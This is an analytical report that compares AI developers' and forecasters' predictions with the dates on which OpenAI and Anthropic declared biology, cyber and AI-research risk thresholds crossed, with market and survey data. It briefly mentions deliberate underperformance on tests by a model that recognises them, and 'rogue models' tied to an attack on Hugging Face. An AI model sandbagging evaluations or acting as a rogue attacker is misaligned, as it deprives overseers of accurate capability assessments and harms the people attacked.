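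Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the steps in making a biological weapon that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook. Models in 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless companies added safeguards.

He called this a straightforward extrapolation. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as effective each year. He measured a model's power roughly by multiplying the three, which gives growth of between 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year. Power would therefore grow 32-fold in two years at the lower rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the higher rate. He had no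 formula linking either number to the missing steps in a biological attack, so the date was mostly a judgement.

Amodei's forecast window, July 2025 to July 2026, was close to the dates of the companies' announcements. Anthropic declared the lower biology threshold crossed two months before the window opened, and OpenAI did so eight days before. But both companies acted as a precaution, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. Nobody has publicly shown that the ability Amodei described existed by July 2026.

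He also suspected that similar misuse might be possible in hacking. OpenAI first declared a model High in cybersecurity 30 months after the testimony, within the window, and first declared one Critical five weeks after the window ended.

In October 2024, Anthropic repeated the warning in *The case for targeted regulation* and said it now believed the risks were "substantially closer". The paper gave hacking as much weight as biology, whereas the testimony had mentioned it mainly in lists of other dangers. As evidence, Anthropic cited the coding benchmark SWE-bench, on which the best score had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. It also cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models had nearly caught up with human experts. Neither benchmark tests dangerous abilities, and Anthropic conceded that models still gave only slightly more help with weapons than existing software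 and the internet.

Anthropic wrote that it had first given the warning "about a year ago", though 15 months had passed since the testimony. Counting from October 2023, a year before that statement, would move the window to October 2025 through October 2026. Both of OpenAI's cyber declarations would fall inside that window, and Anthropic's biology declaration would fall about five months before it.

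### Predicting a level before defining it

In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show recorded in April 2024, Amodei said he thought Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) could easily arrive in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 at any time from 2025 to 2028.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections 13 months later, within the range Dario Amodei had predicted. His ASL-4 prediction is harder to score because, as he told Klein, the company had not fully specified that level. He described two routes to it: a model that greatly increased a state's military capabilities, or one that was close to replicating and surviving without human help. In a November 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described the second route as some amount of acceleration in AI research.

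If that counts, Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 fulfilled the prediction, but the prediction is still unresolved if only weapons count, because Anthropic maintains that its models fall short of CB-2. The prediction is hard to get wrong because it spans four years and the level it names has two possible meanings.

The meaning of ASL-3 changed too. Amodei told Klein that the test might be something like a 20% increase in the risk of biological attack. By March 2025, in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he was describing a very different standard, a model that would let an unskilled person do work that required a PhD in virology. Between the two interviews, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. A company can apply safeguards without establishing what a model can do, as Anthropic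 did with Opus 4, so the change made Amodei's prediction easier to fulfil.

Dario Amodei's interview with Lex Fridman suggests that access to unreleased models wasn't enough to settle when models would reach ASL-3. He called the question "hotly debated" inside Anthropic. He thought ASL-3 was still possible in 2024, though only seven weeks of the year remained. He would not have been surprised if it came in 2025, and would have been very surprised if it took until 2030.

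### Warnings shortly before release

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. *Deep research system card* reported that several tests showed OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and it treated ChatGPT agent as High 142 days after publishing the card.

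OpenAI rewrote its safety framework between the prediction and the outcome, but the meaning of High stayed similar enough for a fair comparison. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* again describes the High threshold as meaningful help to a novice.

The February card also implied that OpenAI's models would reach High in biology before they did in cybersecurity. Deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium in cybersecurity, and it fell short of High even on the most generous scoring, so it was further from High there than in biology. OpenAI later declared the two thresholds crossed in that order.

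The next biology warning came four months later. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported on 18 June that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected this of "some of the successors" of its o3 model, according to Fortune (2025). He added that AI was not yet creating completely new biological threats, a capability closer to the level above High. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the Axios report.

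OpenAI's December 2025 cyber warning, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, was more cautious. It said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. OpenAI based this on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model searches for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

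Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) overstated the certainty of OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had said it was planning as though new models could reach the High level, but had not given a probability. It declared GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity 57 days later.

Outsiders had even less notice of the Critical rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It declared Astra Critical 25 days later.

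Anthropic also gave short notice in biology. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that future models would probably soon be near or over the threshold. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 that year. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections 73 days later, without proof that Opus 4 needed them, so Amodei had predicted something his company could choose to do.

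### Ninety per cent of the code

At the same event, on 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

He did not specify whose code he meant. The most favourable reading is Anthropic's own, since a company that builds coding models is likely to use them more than most. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 and 90% in September, so even on that reading the prediction came true about eight to twelve months after the six-month deadline. The deadline for "essentially all" code passed in March 2026, and Anthropic had still not reached that level six months later.

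Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, but he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. A model can write 90% of the lines while a person makes most of the difficult decisions, so reaching 90% would not have shown that a superhuman coder existed.

Amodei did better at predicting which abilities would improve faster. In April 2024, Klein suggested that coding agents would have an advantage because software gives quick feedback, while it is much harder to tell whether a plan for a child's birthday party is good. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that deal with the outside world or need to learn people's preferences. METR later found that time horizons are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, which fits this prediction.

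His estimate of when agents would work well was much less precise. He thought they needed one to four more generations of models, and that a new generation would appear every four to eight months. He put this at 3 to 24 months, although multiplying his numbers gives 4 to 32.

### Automated research

OpenAI set targets of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target.

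But OpenAI both wrote the definition, which calls for tasks lasting a few days, and took the measurements. Extending the curve that fits its October figures gives a success rate of about one in six for tasks of three working days. This estimate is an extrapolation, and the definition allows for human direction, so the estimate doesn't show that the claim was false. But whether OpenAI met its target depends heavily on how often the intern has to succeed and how much help it can have.

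A target also differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it. The company can spend more on the project if it falls behind, or settle for a weaker version.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his estimates imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it has not happened before then ((0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70).

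In March 2025, Amodei was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years (March 2027 to March 2029) models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work that people do.

The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's deadline for an automated one. These milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but developers no longer clearly predict earlier dates than outside forecasters on this question.

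### Comparing predictions with outcomes

| Date | Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei: serious biological misuse possible in 2–3 years | Anthropic declares CBRN-3, May 2025 | 2 months before the window |
| July 2023 | Amodei: similar misuse possible in hacking | OpenAI declares High, February 2026 | Inside the window |
| April 2024 | Amodei: ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025 | Protections activated, May 2025 | Inside the range |
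| April 2024 | Amodei: ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028 | Research threshold declared, November 2026; CB-2 not reached | Depends on the definition |
| February 2025 | OpenAI: High in biology "in the near future" | Declared July 2025 | 4.7 months later |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | About 8–12 months late |
| March 2025 | Amodei: perhaps essentially all code in 12 months | Still 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 6 months late |
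| June 2025 | OpenAI: forthcoming models will reach High in biology | Declared July 2025 | 1 month later |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: each new model could reach High in hacking | Declared February 2026 | 2 months later |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical in hacking | Declared September 2026 | 25 days later |
| September 2026 (deadline) | OpenAI: automated research intern | Announced 6 September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own measure |
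| November 2026 | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" its research threshold | Declared 8 days later | 8 days later |

A declaration followed each of the short-range warnings within five months, but the warnings gave no deadlines, so it is unclear what would have counted as a miss. OpenAI was already testing Astra when it issued its August warning, which made the warning closer to advance notice of a decision than to a forecast. It was still useful, but 25 days is very little time for a hospital or a power company to improve its defences.

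Amodei's testimony came about two years before the first declarations, which gave governments time to prepare. It also set a deadline, so its timing could have been clearly wrong. The early warning and the deadline make it the most impressive prediction in the table, despite doubts about whether the biological capability had really arrived.

The developers were mostly right about order. In 2023 Amodei predicted that biology and other misuse would come before autonomous systems, and in February 2025 OpenAI said biology was closer than hacking to its High level. Anthropic and OpenAI declared the lower biology level first, then the lower hacking level, and Anthropic's declaration for research came last. But developers are more cautious about biology, so they were partly predicting their own behaviour.

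Hacking has so far come ahead of biology at the upper level, an order that none of these predictions gave. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it had been clear to Anthropic that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons or misbehave dangerously on its own. He conceded that the exact form of the risks, and how best to test for them, had been less clear.

### When the forecaster is also the judge

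The companies that make these predictions also define the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's policy has its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board then approves in consultation with a separate trust. Amodei, the chief executive, made most of Anthropic's predictions about the thresholds and could also propose changing them.

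In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, its policy included thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a rigorous process for revising it. Such revisions can be reasonable, but they make earlier forecasts harder to score.

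A company also has a lot of freedom in how it reports a test. Deep research solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges when OpenAI gave it 12 attempts at each and access to the web, and 47% without the web. On a single attempt with the web it solved 29.6%, which fell to 17.7% after OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online. To its credit, OpenAI published all four figures. A company that published only the 70% figure would make the danger seem much closer than one that published only the 17.7% figure.

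Outsiders can't easily compare these scores with later ones either. GPT-5 is newer than the model behind deep research, yet OpenAI reported a score of only 27% for it, probably because the tests or the scoring had changed. In February, OpenAI had warned that such challenges cover only a small part of a real attack, because each one is known to contain a flaw and has no defenders. In December, it still used scores on these challenges as its main numerical evidence.

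There are still good reasons to take the predictions seriously. Developers see results that nobody else can, and false alarms damage their credibility. Amodei told Fridman that it was "dangerous to cry wolf" about models that people could see were harmless. Strong safeguards also burden the company, so it has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed too early. When METR gained access to Anthropic's internal data, it found that progress had sped up almost as much as the doubling Anthropic was about to declare.

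Developers' warnings are open to suspicion because a warning about a powerful model also advertises it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) began by describing how its models were helping drug research, and its December post mentioned the benefits for cyberdefence. Anthropic's October 2024 warning supported its call for governments to act within 18 months. Critics suspect that AI companies want rules that will protect them from competitors, though Amodei told Fridman that they weren't inventing the dangers for that purpose. His prediction about code had a more obvious commercial use, since Anthropic sells coding tools.

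The scores are consistent with both readings, but the developers did best where they controlled the outcome. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 protections whenever it chose, and OpenAI could decide that its intern was good enough. The prediction that AI would write 90% of the code, which no developer could make true by announcing it, was clearly wrong. The sample is small, and OpenAI had substantial test results to support its declaration of Critical. Still, a developer deserves less credit for correctly predicting its own announcement than for correctly predicting something that other people can measure.

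In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify the results of any AI company's safety tests. A month later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lex Fridman that nobody could trust AI companies, including Anthropic, to keep to voluntary plans without oversight.

Outsiders have since checked some of the predictions. The best check is in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute recorded complete attacks in its own network simulation two months after OpenAI first declared High capability in this area. In biology, the laboratory trial tested for something close to the ability the developers had warned about and did not find it.

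Anthropic's 90% figure for coding comes from a stock market filing, which makes it more credible than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Outsiders still can't check the figure against the code. METR could examine the pace of research at Anthropic, but OpenAI's claim about its research intern rests on the company's own measurements. OpenAI could make its March 2028 target easier to check by publishing in advance the tasks an automated researcher must complete, the success rate it must reach and how much human help it may have.

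## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

People outside the AI companies have forecast the same announcements on public platforms. Unlike the developers, they can't make a forecast come true by issuing a statement. But most of the questions still depend on what developers choose to declare, and few people answered them.

The two main platforms are Manifold and Metaculus. On Manifold, people trade with play money. A share in an outcome pays one unit if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.23 implies a chance of about 23%. The person who opens a market usually judges which outcome occurred. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities or ranges of dates instead of betting, and the site combines them into a community prediction. For questions about dates, the headline figure is the median.

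### Bets on which threshold comes first

In December 2023, the month OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, Mowshowitz opened the Manifold market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. It attracted 47 traders. The table gives its prices in April 2026.

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| A model does new machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | 23% |
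| A model writes content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 19% |
| A model lets someone with one introductory course create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat | 17% |
| A model develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself | 15% |
| A model enables a novel CBRN threat | 7% |
| A model attacks a hardened target after receiving a detailed strategy | 4% |
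| Nobody knows of any such model by 2030 | 15% |

The traders had almost no view about the order. When outcomes are grouped by domain, the prices are 24% for CBRN weapons, 23% for research, 19% for hacking and 19% for persuasion. Research looks like the favourite only because the list splits weapons and hacking into two outcomes each.

The Manifold prices were also the same as in July 2025, even though OpenAI first declared High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. The market may not pay out until 2030, and its total trading volume was only about 2,300 units of play money, so traders didn't have much reason to correct a stale price.

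The market was still open in April 2026, nine months after OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Mowshowitz had promised to pick a winner once he was at least 90% confident that a model had met one of the conditions, and OpenAI's precautionary declaration doesn't justify that much confidence. He counts models from any developer, including unreleased ones. If one model meets two conditions at once, he will choose the condition it exceeds more impressively.

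Traders found the conditions hard to interpret. One pointed out that existing models could already give advice on a simple chemical weapon, and Mowshowitz replied that this presumably wouldn't count. Others objected that people with an undergraduate education could already create such threats, since the hard part is getting materials and equipment. One suggested a much clearer test, in which an expert builds a novel weapon and then says it would have been impossible without the model. Another was tempted to argue that models had already met the persuasion condition, because human propaganda had never swayed an election either.

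OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, so it is unlikely to declare the persuasion condition met, and Mowshowitz would have to judge it himself. Of the other conditions, the one for autonomous exploits has the best evidence, from OpenAI's tests of Astra. But the novice-weapon condition would win if Mowshowitz decided that a model had met it in 2025.

In either case, the traders would have done about as well as someone who gave each of the seven outcomes an equal chance. Their squared errors across the outcomes add up to 0.87 if autonomous exploits are the winner and 0.83 if the novice weapon is, compared with 0.86 for equal chances.

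### Misuse or autonomy

Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, a model could reach AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) either by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing a low level of autonomous ability. In Manifold's market *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, 21 traders put the chance that the misuse route would come first at 90%.

After Anthropic restructured its policy, the market's creator adapted the rules in May 2025. Misuse would win if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before it passed either its AI research threshold or a test based on software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

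That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because of its possible biological abilities. A trader asked whether this settled the market. According to Manifold, the market's creator replied, "a bit dicey, but I think not yet", because Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the threshold. In October 2025 the price was still 90%.

The traders were right about why Anthropic would introduce the protections, and they probably also have a good claim to a payout by now. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, which replaced CBRN-3, and seven weeks later it declared that its research threshold had been met. Someone who had bet on autonomy could object that the software test was met first, since METR had put Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. But the rules depend on Anthropic's claims, not METR's measurements.

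The Opus 4 announcement was treated differently in other markets. Mowshowitz's Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3 as defined by Anthropic?*, which had 60 traders, resolved YES on 23 May 2025, one day after Opus 4's release. Its predecessor on Manifold, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, had resolved NO. For that earlier market, Mowshowitz had promised to use his best judgement and give a lot of weight to what Anthropic said.

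The creator of the Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3 before the end of 2025?* was about to settle that market too, until a trader quoted Anthropic's admission that it had not yet determined the model's status. The creator's rules required an announcement "without hedging", so the creator decided to wait.

One Manifold market creator counts a precautionary declaration as a crossing, while another treats it as a hedge. A trader who made the same prediction about the same model could therefore have won in one market and still be waiting in the other, which makes it hard to use Manifold's results as a record of foresight.

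Traders also predicted a date that was somewhat too early. In Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, a market on the arrival of ASL-3, 13 traders gave a combined 79% to the quarters up to March 2025. Anthropic's announcement came in the next quarter, which had no option of its own and so fell under "Other", at 16%.

### Dates for individual thresholds

In June and July 2025, Metaculus opened a series of questions about when OpenAI and Anthropic would report reaching each of their risk thresholds. The most popular, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the following risk levels on AI Self-improvement?* (2025), had 45 forecasters. The matching questions about cybersecurity and about biology and chemistry had one forecaster each, so each median is one person's forecast.

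Only three people answered Metaculus' question about Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold, and only two answered its question about Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research. Nobody answered Metaculus' *When will 75% accuracy be reached on LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios* (2025), which is about a test of planning laboratory work.

| Threshold | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome by late November 2026 |
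|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | 1 | 14 April 2026 | 17 July 2025: 9 months earlier |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | 1 | 20 April 2026 | 5 February 2026: 2.5 months earlier |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | 1 | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026: 8 months earlier |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | 1 | 16 August 2027 | Not declared |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | 45 | 16 December 2028 | November 2026: about 25 months earlier |
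| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | 45 | September 2031 | Not declared |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | 2 | 14 August 2027 | Anthropic replaced the threshold |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | 3 | 16 October 2027 | Anthropic replaced the threshold; CB-2 not reached |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | 2 | 22 February 2028 | Anthropic replaced the threshold |

OpenAI has declared four of these thresholds crossed, each time before the median forecast. Half of all outcomes should come before a well-judged median, so one early arrival would not suggest bias. All four would come early by chance one time in sixteen if the thresholds were independent. But faster AI progress brings all of them forward, so the pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it would be for independent thresholds.

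The forecast for biology became obsolete 16 days after the question opened, when OpenAI declared High. OpenAI had already warned in June that upcoming models would reach that level. Forecasters had also underestimated the chance in December 2024, when nine people answering the AI Digest survey on Metaculus gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would report High for CBRN by the end of 2025.

Metaculus forecasters were the largest group and made the largest error. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card in which OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach High in self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it sooner. When the Metaculus question had 42 forecasters, the median dates were April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. Forecasters had since moved both to earlier dates, High by less than four months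 and Critical by about 13 months. OpenAI's declaration still came about two years before the revised median for High.

Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* copied the Metaculus question, and its traders were a little closer, though there were only three of them. They gave 20% to a declaration "before H2 2026" and 31% to one "before H1 2027". The second label most naturally means before January 2027, so they gave what happened about a 31% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.48. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better.

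OpenAI has now declared High capability in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, in that order. The Metaculus medians had the same order, but the medians for biology and cybersecurity were only six days apart. The forecasters who put self-improvement last expected it more than two and a half years after cybersecurity, but OpenAI declared it after about nine months.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI may also have declared the ability some time after its models had it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network. He argued that if such an attack didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought OpenAI might require something more severe, such as control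 over the core of an operating system. OpenAI announced 38 days later that Astra had reached Critical. The Metaculus question depends on OpenAI's report, so Wildeford's argument couldn't have settled it, but an earlier crossing would mean that the April 2027 forecast was too late by an even wider margin.

### When Anthropic replaces a threshold

Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 is much harder to match with the Metaculus questions. AI R&D-4 meant a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. AI R&D-5 meant a model that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a combined measure of growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Anthropic defined this as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. AI R&D-5 is the closer match because the threshold Anthropic declared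 met in November is also a doubling, though against a different baseline.

On that reading, the declaration came 15 months before the median forecast, and the forecasters wrongly expected CBRN-4 first. If the declaration counts as AI R&D-4, it came nine months before the median, and the forecasters were right that AI R&D would come first.

The declaration may satisfy neither question, because both require Anthropic to report that an AI system has reached a level, and Anthropic named no model. In an earlier filing, it had told investors that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner notes that it dropped this line on 10 November, and he found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also conceded on 2 November that it had failed in the past to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A question that depends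 on Anthropic's reports could therefore resolve to a date that is too late, even if its wording matched the declaration.

The probability in a newer forecast depends heavily on what counts as a formal determination. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* (2026), apparently produced by FutureSearch's forecasting software, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will make one by 21 May 2027. Either a formal statement that a model has crossed one of the next thresholds or the activation of the matching safeguards would count. November's declaration does not count by itself because it concerned Anthropic as a whole.

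FutureSearch considers the safeguards the most likely route. Anthropic's roadmap sets targets of comprehensive monitoring of its AI development by 1 January 2027 and a framework on the pace of development two weeks later. Its next risk report is due around February. But Anthropic could miss the roadmap's dates, which aren't binding, or describe the measures as ordinary policy updates. The 78% is mainly a forecast of what Anthropic will call its safeguards, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of a new dangerous ability.

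FutureSearch also lists a second cyber tier among the levels that would count. The tier comes from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which grades hacking ability. Anthropic's main safety policy, the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for hacking. According to FutureSearch, Mythos 5.2 remains in the lower tier because it cannot carry out novel attacks autonomously.

An older bet on the same step shows how little a price can mean in a small market. In Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, five traders gave a 50% chance to a crossing before the first half of 2028 and 48% to one before the second half. These prices contradict each other, because anything that happens before the first half also happens before the second. The first price had been 43% when the market had four traders. Another 39 units of play money in trading moved it by seven percentage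 points and created the contradiction.

### A forecast for biology alone

Ånestrand's *AI and Biological Risk* (2025) forecasts four stages of biological ability. The stages depend on whether a model helps novices or experts and whether the work requires new research.

| Who gets help | Kind of work | Closest threshold | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Known threats | None | Already passed |
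| Novices | Known threats | High, CBRN-3 | Late 2025 |
| Experts | Novel threats | Critical, CBRN-4 | Late 2026 |
| Novices | Novel threats | None | Early 2028 |

The last stage would be like an expert virologist guiding a few biology graduates through new research using only calls and emails. Ånestrand thought this would be very hard even for a human expert, because some laboratory steps are much easier to show than to describe. Ånestrand expected models to manage it only shortly before they matched humans in general.

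These forecasts concern what models can actually do. Before Ånestrand wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI had each treated a model as reaching the novice threshold as a precaution, without establishing that it did. Ånestrand thought models were probably still a few months short of the threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this view, though it can't show whether models gained the ability by the end of the year.

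Ånestrand used METR's time horizons for the forecast about experts working on novel threats, reasoning that a model able to finish complex eight-hour tasks fairly reliably could automate much of an expert's work. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Two doublings of four months each would take the 50% horizon past eight hours in April 2026. Ånestrand assumed that the 80% horizon was a quarter as long, which added two more doublings and gave a forecast of December 2026.

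Opus 4.6 passed the first of these marks early, reaching about 12 hours in February. The longest 80% horizon was just over three hours in May. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached eight hours in late October. Yet in November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, partly because of its poor scientific judgement. OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High in biology.

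Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new models did slightly worse than before on the biology tests for a High rating and made a little progress on those for a Critical rating. He doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. If the ratings are right, software horizons grew roughly on Ånestrand's schedule but the biological ability did not, which is a good reason not to use coding tests to predict when models will reach biological thresholds. The forecast hasn't clearly failed, since a median of late 2026 leaves a 50% chance that the ability arrives later.

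### From dates to the odds of an order

Separate forecasts of when two capabilities will arrive don't directly give the chance that one will come before the other. Capability A could have an earlier median arrival date than capability B and still be more likely than not to come second.

Suppose A has a 51% chance of arriving in 2027 and otherwise arrives in 2035. B has a 40% chance of arriving in 2026 and otherwise arrives in 2028. A's median is 2027 and B's is 2028. But A comes first only if it arrives in 2027 and B arrives in 2028. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.51 × 0.60, or about 31%.

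With smoother forecasts, the calculation needs three things: the gap between the medians, the uncertainty about each date, and how closely the two dates move together. If both dates follow bell curves that vary jointly in the usual way (a bivariate normal distribution), the chance that A comes first is

P = Φ(gap ÷ √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)).

The gap is B's median minus A's. The spreads σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two arrival dates, and ρ is the correlation between the dates, which ranges from −1 to 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the time between the two arrivals. Φ converts the result to a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50% and Φ(1) about 84%.

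The Metaculus median dates are April 2027 for Critical hacking and December 2028 for High self-improvement, a gap of 1.65 years. Suppose each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the dates are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 years, and the chance that hacking comes first is Φ(1.65/2.12), or about 78%. If the dates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.16 years and the chance rises to 92%.

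A correlation between the two abilities' arrival dates makes their order more certain because much of the uncertainty is then about AI progress as a whole. If progress is faster than expected, both abilities arrive early, and their order stays the same. The four early declarations are consistent with this. The correlation would be lower if an obstacle such as slow laboratory work in biology affected only one domain, or if companies moved staff and computing power from one domain to another.

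Hacking did come first, but OpenAI's two declarations were less than three months apart. With a spread of 1.5 years, a self-improvement declaration as early as November 2026 had only about an 8% chance. The forecasters could therefore be right about the order but badly wrong about the gap, which matters more to anyone who hoped to use that time to prepare.

Small gaps between medians carry almost no information about order. The same spreads give these results:

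| Forecast order | Gap between medians | Chance if independent | Chance at a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology before High in hacking | 6 days | 50% | 51% |
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 before CBRN-4 | 63 days | 53% | 56% |
| Critical hacking before Critical biology | 115 days | 56% | 61% |
| Critical hacking before High self-improvement | 603 days | 78% | 92% |

The assumed spread of 1.5 years is probably too wide for events that forecasters expected within a year. Even with a spread of six months, the six-day gap between the biology and hacking dates would imply a chance of no more than 52% that the one with the earlier date would come first. The lone forecasters on those two questions had the order right, but their dates implied nearly even odds.

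Metaculus can supply some of the formula's inputs. It collects the dates by which forecasters see a 25% and a 75% chance of arrival, and if the forecast follows a bell curve, those dates are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. Separate questions about each capability can't be used to estimate the correlation between arrival dates, however many people answer them. A market on the order itself removes the need for that estimate, provided that enough people trade and the market's creator sets a clear rule for precautionary declarations.

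## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Few people answered the threshold questions on prediction platforms. In surveys, hundreds of people answer the same set of questions, which makes it easier to compare their forecasts for hacking, biology, coding and research. But survey organisers have asked about only a few dangerous capabilities, and seldom at the levels at which developers apply their strongest safeguards.

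AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran one of the most relevant surveys with the AI Futures Project. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the levels of eleven measures at the end of 2025. Five were test scores and four were OpenAI's risk ratings. The other two were AI companies' revenue and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

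Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks, so the respondents were volunteers who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The answers are a good guide to what people worried about fast AI progress expected, but not to the views of biologists or security professionals.

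### OpenAI's risk ratings

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. Respondents gave the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher rating than o1-preview's. That was OpenAI's most advanced released model when the survey opened. The last column of the table is the squared error used in the Brier score.

| Category | Rating at the start | Rating in the question | Median probability | Result | Squared error |
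|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category | – |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

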